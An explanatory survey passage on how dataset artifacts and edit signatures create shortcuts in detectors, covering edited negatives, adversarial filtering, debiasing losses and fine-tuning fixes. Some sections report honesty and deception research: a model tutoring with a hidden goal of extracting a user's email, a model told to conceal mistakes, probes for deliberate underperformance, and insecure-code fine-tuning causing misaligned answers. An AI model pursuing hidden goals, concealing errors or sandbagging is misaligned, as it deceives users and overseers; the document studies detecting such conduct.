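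In *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) tested such models with three captions per image. For the original caption "cutting board next to pan", the edited negative replaced "next to" with "far from", and the label-preserving edit replaced it with "near". Other edits swapped phrases, either changing the meaning or preserving it. A model got an image right only if it scored both correct captions above the wrong one, so random scoring would get a third of images right. Kamath and colleagues also measured brittleness, the share of images for which the wrong caption scored between the two correct ones.

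One model, DAC-LLM, ranked the original caption above the wrong one for 87.6% of the images whose captions had words replaced, but ranked both the original and the harmless edit above the wrong caption for only 48.9%. Its average score was 0.160 for originals, 0.134 for wrong captions and 0.131 for harmless edits, so harmless edits lowered the score slightly more than harmful ones. Kamath and colleagues explain that every small edit in training had made a caption wrong, so the model could meet the training objective through "perturbation detection" alone.

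They then trained CLIP on 591,753 captions, each with an edited negative. In one version, each caption also had a label-preserving edit:

| Training | Test edits | Original above wrong caption | Both correct captions above it | Brittleness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | Replacements | 61.6% | 46.8% | 23.2% |
| Edited negatives | Replacements | 73.9% | 55.7% | 21.0% |
| Both kinds of edit | Replacements | 69.0% | 58.0% | 16.9% |
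| Ordinary CLIP | Swaps | 60.5% | 49.6% | 21.7% |
| Edited negatives | Swaps | 74.3% | 60.5% | 25.1% |
| Both kinds of edit | Swaps | 73.2% | 61.1% | 22.9% |

Label-preserving edits reduced brittleness, but they raised accuracy on the three-caption test by only 2.3 points for replacements and 0.6 points for swaps. They lowered accuracy on the usual two-caption test by 4.9 points for replacements and 1.1 points for swaps, so a builder who ran only that test would have rejected these edits.

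The design may have limited the benefit. Half of the correct captions were unedited, so an edited caption was more likely to be wrong than an unedited one. In the earlier worked example, a detector trained on data like this kept some of its weight on the signature. The two kinds of edit may also have left different traces, because a language model wrote the label-preserving edits and a rule-based program made the negatives.

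The remedy also needs to cover each edit type. A model trained on both meaning-changing and meaning-preserving replacements, but not on swaps, had a brittleness of 26.5% on swaps, worse than ordinary CLIP. Kamath and colleagues argue that loose paraphrases cannot replace minimal edits and make models more sensitive to harmless changes. Their figures only partly support this. When another team added paraphrases to its training data, brittleness rose from 20.8% to 22.8% on swaps but fell from 39.9% to 29.8% on replacements.

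The same approach can help when a text's source predicts its label. *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (Su, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) used data in which ChatGPT had written half of the fake articles and none of the real ones. On celebrity news, ten detectors caught 98–100% of the fake articles written by ChatGPT but only 56–78% of those written by people. They also did much worse on real news after ChatGPT had paraphrased it. Adding paraphrased real news to the training data narrowed the accuracy gap between human and machine text.

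### Rewriting every text

A builder can go further and pass every text, including natural negatives, through the same rewriter before training, then do the same to each new text before the detector classifies it. *Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested three kinds of rewriting on 16 misinformation benchmarks: paraphrasing, summarizing the facts, and making the style neutral, for example in sentiment.

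To create a shortcut, they had Llama 3 8B give the texts a misleading trait. For sentiment, misinformation might be mostly negative and real news mostly positive in training, with the pairing reversed in the test. These are BERT's average accuracies:

| Added trait | No remedy | Paraphrase | Summary | Neutral style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rewriting | 17.3% | 38.8% | 44.1% | 29.9% |
| Sentiment | 9.1% | 14.7% | 40.0% | 34.9% |
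| Formal or informal tone | 8.8% | 58.6% | 55.9% | 57.1% |
| Simple or complex words | 7.0% | 63.4% | 45.2% | 49.1% |
| Author's apparent age | 73.4% | 71.1% | 71.7% | 71.8% |

The largest improvement Wan and colleagues report, 838%, is a rise from 6.8% to 63.9% for one detector. BERT's accuracy was 78.1% without any added trait, and no kind of rewriting brought it back to that level. Several results are still below 50%, which suggests that BERT still followed the misleading trait more often than not.

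The last row gives an idea of how much rewriting itself lowers accuracy. Llama largely failed to imitate authors of different ages, so there was little shortcut to remove, yet rewriting still lowered BERT's accuracy by about 2 points. Another detector, DeBERTa, lost 5 points when the texts were summaries. Wan and colleagues suggest that the rewriting may have subtly changed whether some texts were true.

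These traits were all stylistic. An edit can also leave a signature in the content, which a faithful paraphrase would preserve. For example, a paraphrase of the sentence about "coach Bordeaux" would still have a city's name in place of a person's.

Paraphrasing can also remove features that a detector can legitimately use. *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (Das and Dodge, 2025) tested detectors on real and fake news items that three language models had paraphrased. On COVID-19 news, all 17 detectors did worse on the paraphrases. Their F1 scores fell by about 1 to 5 points when GPT did the paraphrasing and by 3 to 7 points with Pegasus, an older model. Some paraphrases had a different sentiment from the original even though their BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning, was high.

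The lower scores may partly reflect unfamiliar wording, which training on paraphrases could correct. On a second dataset, of political statements, paraphrasing raised some detectors' scores and lowered others. For lie detection, however, paraphrasing risks removing real evidence, since an answer may be evasive because it is a lie, and a paraphraser may make it direct.

### More varied edits

Joshi and He's finding that narrow edits can do harm led Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022), in *CORE*, to look for a wider range of changes in existing text. People and language models tend to repeat a few easy edits, such as adding "not". CORE gives a language model words from a real sentence with a different label and asks it to work them into the edit. It has four steps:

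1. Train a search program on pairs of texts with opposite labels. The program learns to place a text close to its opposite and far from its own paraphrases.
2. For each example to be edited, search 7 or 8 million text excerpts for ones likely to have a different label.
3. Reduce the retrieved excerpts to a list of keywords.
4. Give GPT-3 the original, the keywords, four demonstrations and the instructions that Kaushik and colleagues wrote for crowd workers, and ask for a small edit that changes the label.

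For instance, one premise from MultiNLI supports the hypothesis "My taxes are $135". Without retrieval, GPT-3 just added "not". With CORE, the search found a sentence about someone's sister spending over $2,000 on a computer, and GPT-3 changed the quantity instead of adding a negation, writing "My taxes are probably over $135".

Across about 9,300 edits for natural language inference, a program classified 7% of CORE's edits as negations and 12% as simple word replacements, compared with 15% and 23% for GPT-3 without retrieval. CORE made fewer of these stock edits by this count, but it is unclear exactly what replaced them because the program could not classify about half of CORE's edits.

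Dixit and colleagues trained DeBERTa on ordinary film reviews plus 1,700 additional texts, then tested it on data from other sources:

| Added training data | Tweets | Short film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3% | 84.6% | 90.0% |
| Ordinary reviews from Amazon | 69.7% | 73.2% | 84.5% |
| Human edits | 75.8% | 88.2% | 91.3% |
| GPT-3 edits without retrieval | 75.9% | 88.4% | 92.3% |
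| CORE edits | 78.1% | 90.8% | 92.0% |

CORE gave the best results on two of the three, although human edits remained better on two sets of minimally edited reviews. For inference, the clearest gain was on HANS, which tests whether models treat shared words as a sign of entailment. Adding 9,500 CORE edits to MultiNLI raised HANS accuracy from 68.2% to 72.6%, while GPT-3's edits without retrieval lowered it to 64.4%. When a standard keyword search replaced CORE's trained search program, accuracy fell to 60.5%.

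The drawback is a large number of wrong labels. When Dixit and colleagues checked 100 edits for each task, they found errors in 41% of the review edits and 40% of the inference edits. The models improved anyway, probably because the edits made up only 7% and 3% of the data. That many errors would undermine a dataset that takes all its negatives from such edits, because each failed edit rewards a detector for recognising the editing instead of judging the truth.

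CORE edits could therefore be useful for a lie or error detector, but people would need to check them. Retrieval can also help human editors directly. In an experiment with 200 MultiNLI examples, edits by people who saw retrieved sentences differed more from the originals than edits by people who did not.

### Filtering out predictable examples

Filtering does not require anyone to know what the signature is. *Adversarial filtering* uses a model to find examples whose labels are easy to predict and then removes them. The best-known version, AFLite, first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested it more widely. It works as follows:

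1. Train a language model on a small part of the dataset, such as 10%, and set that part aside.
2. Use the model to turn each remaining example into a list of numbers.
3. Split these examples at random, train a simple linear classifier on one part, and have it predict the labels of the rest. Repeat this with many different splits.
4. Give each example a predictability score, which is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of all predictions made for it.
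5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, provided that they are above a threshold.
6. Return to the third step, and stop when too few examples exceed the threshold or the dataset reaches its minimum size.

If an example was held out of training in 50 splits and the classifiers got it right 48 times, its score is 0.96, so a threshold of 0.75 would make it a candidate for removal. Repeating the rounds matters because removing one clue can leave another. When Le Bras and colleagues removed the same number of examples in a single round with a single model, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on what was left of SNLI, compared with 62.6% after the full procedure.

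The strictest version cut SNLI's training set from 550,000 examples to 92,000:

| | Full SNLI | Random 92,000 | Filtered 92,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

The filter removed much of the information in the hypothesis, but 48.5% is still well above a third. The lower human score shows another drawback, which is that AFLite removes examples with predictable labels whether they are predictable because of an artifact or because the example is clear. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that it may discard examples that are genuinely easy.

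Training on a more lightly filtered version with 182,000 examples helped most on HANS. In one part of that test, the premise contains the words of the hypothesis in order but doesn't entail the hypothesis. Accuracy there was 46.3% after training on the filtered data, 28.2% after training on all of SNLI, and 19.6% after training on a random sample the same size as the filtered data. Differences on most other tests were small, and training on the random sample worked best for questions that require world knowledge.

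AFLite addresses shortcuts, including edit signatures, but it can narrow a dataset's coverage further. If nearly all negations are easy to predict, the filter may remove most of them, leaving a detector little chance to learn what "not" does. It also can't add comparisons that the dataset lacks. If every negative carries a strong edit signature and no genuine example does, few negatives may remain after filtering.

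### Rebuilding the image-caption tests

*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combined better edits with a simpler form of filtering. In earlier benchmarks, models such as CLIP had to choose between a correct caption and a wrong one that a program had made by replacing, swapping or shuffling words. Many of the wrong captions were absurd or ungrammatical, such as "The grass is eating the horse."

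The artifact often made it possible to choose the correct caption without seeing the image. One text-only model scored each caption's plausibility and another scored its grammar. On nine of ten benchmark tasks, choosing the caption with the higher plausibility or grammar score outperformed the best of 17 versions of CLIP.

To build a replacement, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write wrong captions that were fluent and made sense. They then checked the captions against the images by hand, because an edit such as changing "child" to "girl" might still describe the picture correctly. Finally, they balanced the remaining clues. For every pair, they subtracted the wrong caption's plausibility score from the correct caption's, and did the same with their grammar scores. If 300 pairs had a certain combination of gaps in favour of the correct caption and only 100 had the opposite combination, they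 kept 100 of each.

On the resulting 7,512 examples, both text-only models scored about 50%. The balancing was designed to produce this score, so the score does not rule out clues that neither model measures. ChatGPT wrote all the wrong captions, and a classifier trained to recognise its style might do better than chance.

Hsieh and colleagues also left out negation, because "no" or "not" would have appeared only in wrong captions. This removes the signature, but the dataset loses a type of edit. A builder who wants to keep negations can instead add correct captions that contain them.

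Training with edited negatives looks much less effective on SugarCrepe than on older tests. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, training CLIP on rule-made replacements raised its accuracy on similar replacements from 77.1% to 94.5%, but only from 84.8% to 88.3% on SugarCrepe's. For swaps, accuracy rose by 25.7 points on the older kind and 5.4 points on SugarCrepe's. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the models had mostly learned the artifacts. Higher starting scores on SugarCrepe left less room to improve, but the best of these models still scored 23 points below people on its swaps.

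### Filters depend on the model that does the filtering

Any bias in the models used to balance or filter a dataset carries over into the dataset. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran AFLite on the test sets of four language tasks, using each of 18 models in turn as the filter. They then evaluated separately trained versions of all 18 models on the remaining examples.

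Stronger filters produced harder tests for almost every model. With one of the strongest, no model scored above 45% on MultiNLI, although most had scored between 80% and 90% before. But the models' ranking changed with the filter. When a pretrained model was used to filter the data, that model usually fell several places and never rose. Some changes in rank are unsurprising when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%, but chance alone would not consistently lower the rank of the model used as the filter.

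Stronger filters also kept more of the examples on which human annotators disagreed. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these examples were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. This is a serious problem for deception data, whose labels are already uncertain, because filtering could discard clear lies and keep doubtful ones.

Using several filtering models might reduce the bias against any one of them. Phang and colleagues point out that this would cost much more and would not fix the disputed labels, which appeared with every filter.

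### Collecting natural negatives

Natural negatives avoid the edit signature. If they come from the setting where the detector will be used, they also avoid the mismatch with that setting. Their coverage can still be narrow, as it was for the human-labelled XSum summaries when detectors trained on them were applied to another news collection.

Finding lies that models tell in ordinary use takes a lot of work. Putting models under pressure, as Anthropic's researchers did, produces lies faster, but many of the labels then need correcting.

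A model's own mistakes are easier to elicit than its lies. In an August 2026 post, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested whether those mistakes make better training data for honesty. They started from an existing method, self-report fine-tuning, which trains a model on short conversations where it answers a factual question, wrongly half the time, and is then asked whether it lied. The model learns to admit the wrong answers and stand by the right ones.

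The two versions of the dataset differed only in the source of their wrong answers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered every question in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, ten times, and only questions it got right 40–80% of the time were kept. The on-policy version used wrong answers from those ten attempts. The off-policy version used a wrong option that the model had never chosen. Both versions used the same questions, 594 in one format and 488 in another, with two training examples per question.

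Off-policy training generalised better. In one test, the model acted as a tutor with a hidden goal, such as obtaining the user's email address. When a questioner later asked about the goal directly, the off-policy model scored close to the maximum for admitting it, while the on-policy model scored much lower. In another test, the researchers supplied an answer and told the model to defend it and conceal any mistake. The off-policy model confessed 48 percentage points more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right. For the on-policy model the difference was 5 points, about the same as without training.

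The off-policy model also became less accurate. It gave wrong answers to 48% of the questions that the untrained model could answer correctly, compared with 11% for the on-policy model. The post gives the untrained model's error rate as 9% in one place and essentially zero in another, but the off-policy model's rate is far higher than either. Off-policy training apparently taught the model to give false answers as well as to confess them.

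The on-policy model may have transferred poorly because its wrong answers were sincere mistakes, so it was confessing to lies it had not told. Chaurasia and colleagues tested a version of this idea by comparing wrong answers that the model gave in 13% of attempts on average with ones it gave in 65%. Transfer was equally poor for both. This is evidence that the strength of the model's belief in an answer did not affect transfer, but even the less frequent answers were ones it sometimes gave.

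The off-policy model may also have learned to confess whenever an answer looks unlike its own. This would help in the concealment test, where the researchers supplied the answers, as they had in off-policy training. It does not explain the tutoring result, where the off-policy advantage was largest, because in that test the model itself pursued the hidden goal.

The study used one closed model and mostly a single training run per version, and the concealment test had only 100 questions. It also trained a model to report on itself rather than training a separate detector. Training a separate detector on off-policy falsehoods would not make a chatbot less accurate, because the detector doesn't answer users' questions. However, evidence from summaries and arithmetic suggests that such falsehoods would not help a detector generalise.

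## Can training remove an artifact that is already in the data?

Rebuilding a dataset can cost too much, so researchers have looked for ways to train models on flawed data without teaching them its shortcuts. They developed most of these methods between 2019 and 2021 and tested them on BERT. A common test was the symmetric set of fact-checking pairs, in which a claim's wording gives no clue to the label.

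### Giving the exceptions more weight

Schuster and colleagues, who wrote the symmetric pairs, also tried to weaken the link between giveaway phrases and labels in FEVER's training data. They gave each training example *i* a weight of 1 + α_i, where α_i is positive. For a phrase *j* and a label *c*, the bias is then

*b*(*j*, *c*) = (total weight of the claims with phrase *j* and label *c*) / (total weight of all claims with phrase *j*).

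Before training BERT, they chose the α values that minimised

Σ_j max_c *b*(*j*, *c*) + λ‖α‖.

The first term is smallest when every phrase is spread evenly over the three labels. The second discourages very large weights, and λ sets the balance between the two. They then trained BERT as usual, but multiplied each example's loss by its weight.

Reweighting cut the share of "did not" occurrences found in refuted claims from 83% to 35%, close to an even three-way split. Suppose 100 claims contain the phrase and 83 are refuted. To reach 35%, the other 17 need an average weight of at least nine, so a wrong label on one of them would affect training about nine times as much as usual.

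BERT's accuracy rose from 58.3% to 61.6% on the newly written symmetric pairs and fell from 86.2% to 84.6% on ordinary FEVER data. The gain is small even though all ten phrases most associated with refutation ended up between 30% and 35%. One possible reason is that the weights balance phrases one at a time, which can leave clues in combinations of phrases.

Reweighting also needs exceptions to work with. If a trace of editing appears only in negatives, *b* is 1 whatever the weights are.

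### Training alongside a biased model

A *product of experts* combines the main model with a second model that can only learn the shortcut. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, used a biased model that saw the claim but not the evidence. During training, the two models' probabilities for each label *y* are multiplied and rescaled to add up to 1:

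*p*(*y*) = *p*_biased(*y*) *p*_main(*y*) / Σ_k *p*_biased(*k*) *p*_main(*k*).

The main model learns from the error of this combined prediction. After training, the developers discard the biased model and use the main model alone.

Suppose there are two labels, and the biased model gives "refuted" a probability of 0.9 whenever a claim contains "did not". The main model has learned nothing yet and gives each label 0.5. If the claim is in fact refuted, the combined probability of the correct label is

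(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

The gradient on the main model's score for the correct label is 1 minus the combined probability of that label, or 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. In ordinary training it would be 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so including the biased model reduces the gradient to a fifth of its usual size. If the claim is supported instead, the combined probability of the correct label is 0.1, and the gradient grows to 0.9.

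Suppose 90 of 100 claims with "did not" are refuted. Ordinary training pushes the main model towards "refuted" with a total force of 90 × 0.5 and away from it with 10 × 0.5. Adding the biased model changes these forces to 90 × 0.1 and 10 × 0.9, which cancel. The main model then learns nothing from the phrase alone, so it has to use the evidence to reduce its error.

The method also works in the earlier example, where *r* measured the property and *s* measured a trace of editing. A biased model trained only on *s* would learn the score −3*s* + 4.5. The best combined score is still 2*r* − 3*s* + 4.5, which leaves 2*r* for the main model to learn. Used without the biased model, the main model would then catch 84% of natural negatives instead of 24%, even though every negative in its training data was edited.

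This result requires that *r* and *s* vary independently within each class, that the biased model has no access to *r*, and that the classes overlap in *s*. If the trace identified every negative with certainty, the biased model would always be right, the gradient would vanish and the main model would learn nothing.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy on the symmetric FEVER test from 56.5% to 66.3%. The effect on ordinary data is unclear. They report a small rise, from 86.0% to 86.5%, but in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) quote the second figure as 84.5%, which would be a fall.

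Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) later found a smaller benefit in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, where they reimplemented several methods in the same code and averaged five runs of each. The product of experts with a claim-only model gained 5.9 points, from 56.0% to 61.9%.

They also tested how easily a linear probe could detect negation in a claim from BERT's internal representation. On FEVER, this was slightly easier for all seven corrected models than for ordinary BERT, although some differences were within the variation between runs. A fact-checking model has to detect negation, so this is not a fault in itself. But it shows that a model's predictions can become less biased while a probe can still find the cue in its activations.

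### When nobody knows what the shortcut is

A claim-only model is useful only if the developer already suspects that the claims contain the artifact. Sanh and colleagues instead used a weak model that saw the whole input, assuming that a small model learns mostly shortcuts. Their weak model had 4 million parameters, compared with BERT's 110 million.

In 43% of the 1,000 MultiNLI training examples on which the weak model was most confidently wrong, the hypothesis contained a negation and the model predicted contradiction. In another 43%, the two sentences shared many words and the model predicted entailment. The model had therefore learned two well-known shortcuts without anyone specifying them.

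Training BERT with this weak model raised its accuracy from 26.7% to 56.4% on the HANS pairs whose sentences share words but whose premise does not entail the hypothesis. Accuracy fell from 98.1% to 81.1% on the HANS pairs that are entailments, and from 84.5% to 81.4% on ordinary MultiNLI data. On fact-checking, accuracy rose from 55.1% to 60.0% on the symmetric pairs and fell from 85.6% to 82.0% on ordinary data.

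The weak model must not be too capable. When Sanh and colleagues used one with 41 million parameters, the main model scored 97% on the non-entailed HANS pairs but 3% on the entailed ones and 28% on MultiNLI, which is worse than guessing. This weak model had learned much of the real task as well as the shortcuts, so the main model learned mostly from the examples the weak model got wrong.

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, weakened the biased model by limiting its training data instead of its size. They trained a copy of BERT on a small sample, such as 2,000 examples for MultiNLI, because BERT tends to learn shortcuts first. They tried three ways of using its predictions, including reweighting and a product of experts. These raised accuracy on the symmetric pairs by only 2 to 3 points from a baseline of 63.1%.

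Utama and colleagues gradually reduced the biased model's influence during training to recover some of the accuracy lost on ordinary data. A modest reduction helped, but when they removed the influence completely by the end of training, in a test on paraphrases, the main model's performance on the challenge set fell back to the baseline. BERT evidently relied on the shortcut again as soon as the ordinary loss rewarded it.

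### Fine-tuning on a few corrected examples

Thorne and Vlachos first trained models on all of FEVER and then briefly on about 700 symmetric pairs. Fine-tuning of this kind can make a model forget its original task, so they added a penalty called *elastic weight consolidation*. The loss becomes

*L* = *L*_new + Σ_i (λ/2) *F*_i (θ_i − θ_i*)².

Here *L*_new is the ordinary loss on the new pairs, θ_i is one of the model's parameters, and θ_i* is its value before fine-tuning. *F*_i estimates how sensitive the model's predictions on the original data are to that parameter. The penalty therefore lets unimportant parameters move freely and holds important ones near their old values. These are the average accuracies over five runs:

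| Training | BERT, symmetric pairs | BERT, ordinary data | RoBERTa, symmetric pairs | RoBERTa, ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER only | 74.8% | 86.9% | 78.3% | 88.1% |
| FEVER with the new pairs mixed in | 79.2% | 86.9% | 87.0% | 88.1% |
| FEVER, then the new pairs | 87.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% | 82.5% |
| FEVER, then the new pairs with the penalty | 85.1% | 82.2% | 89.6% | 85.1% |

Fine-tuning had lowered accuracy on ordinary data, and the penalty recovered a little under half of that drop. Part of the drop was specific to this setup, because the new pairs had only two of FEVER's three labels. Thorne and Vlachos attribute the forgetting to this difference.

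For RoBERTa, mixing the 700 pairs into the original training data looks like the better choice. It gave most of the improvement with no downside, even though the new pairs made up less than 1% of the data. BERT benefited less from mixing.

These gains are larger than those of the other methods, but the models were trained on pairs built in the same way as the test pairs. The two sets of gains are also not directly comparable, because Thorne and Vlachos used a different release of the symmetric set.

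### What a different training method can't fix

Some loss of accuracy on ordinary FEVER data is expected, because those data contain the same shortcut as the training set, and a model that stops using it will miss some examples it would otherwise have gotten right. This makes it hard to choose how strong a correction should be, since a developer who compared models only on ordinary data would often choose no correction. Some of the loss is harmful, however, as the drop in accuracy on entailed HANS pairs shows.

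Success on the symmetric pairs also doesn't show whether a model catches errors that nobody planted.

These methods also can't add a kind of negative that is missing from the data. If every edited negative contains a negation or a swapped name, reweighting won't produce a summary that credits the museum's east wing to a shipping family the article never mentions. Reweighting could even narrow the coverage, because the main model learns least from the types of edit that a biased model recognises most easily.

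### Newer methods for language models

Recent work has adapted some of these ideas to larger models. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4, and all other reviews had a rating of 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this pattern.

When the training prompts included an instruction to rate reviews higher if they mentioned ambiance, the model recovered most of the lost accuracy on test prompts without the instruction. The instruction seems to work much like the biased model in a product of experts, since it accounts for the shortcut during training and is absent afterwards. An instruction that named the wrong cue, such as food, worked much less well, so the developer still has to know what the shortcut is. For edited negatives,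 the instruction might say to treat clumsy sentences as false, but the experiment did not test the method on traces of editing.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, proposed a method that needs no description of the shortcut. It has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model normally.
2. In each part of the model that fine-tuning adjusts, find the single direction that accounts for most of the change.
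3. Start again from the original model, and remove the component along that direction from every gradient.

They tested the new method on a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to write insecure code, a task that also makes models give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Normal fine-tuning produced misaligned answers 59.1% of the time, or 4.0% after the team excluded incoherent answers. With the new method, both figures were zero. The model still learned the intended task, as the share of its code with vulnerabilities fell only from 93.9% to 92.3%. In another experiment, which used financial advice with a right-wing slant, the method cut the model's political drift by more than half.

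The method assumes that the shortcut dominates the change and that the intended task is spread over many directions. That is plausible for writing code, but less so for a detector that only has to separate true from false, because that distinction could itself be the dominant direction. The method would then remove what the detector was supposed to learn.

For deception probes, the best results so far come from changing the data. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe on examples where truth and obedience conflict. Across three language models, it was the only probe in their comparison whose AUROC on the characters' answers never fell below 0.900. Yoo and Skapars did not change the data but had a language model choose the probe's components, which produced the uneven gains described earlier. A probe with the same number of components, chosen because they varied most in the training data,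 did worse on both insider-trading reports and deliberate underperformance, so using fewer components does not explain the gains.

Work on reward models has mostly dealt with length and style. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a second model to predict reward from length, then penalises the reward model if its scores correlate with those predictions. *CoLD* (2025) applies a similar idea to models that score individual reasoning steps. *SteerRM* (2026) suppresses internal features linked to style when the reward model is used, without changing its training. This raised average accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench, a test of reward models, by 7.3 points across six models.

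A correlation penalty is poorly suited to a dataset in which every rejected answer is edited and no preferred answer is. If a trace of editing marks exactly the rejected answers, a reward uncorrelated with that trace must have the same average in both groups, so the penalty would work against the preferences the reward model is meant to learn. Length doesn't create this conflict because it varies within both groups, so a reward can be uncorrelated with length and still be higher for better answers. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, argue that the factors behind genuine preferences can be recovered even without a label for the misleading ones. Their guarantee depends on assumptions about how the data arose, which a dataset with such a perfect trace might not satisfy.
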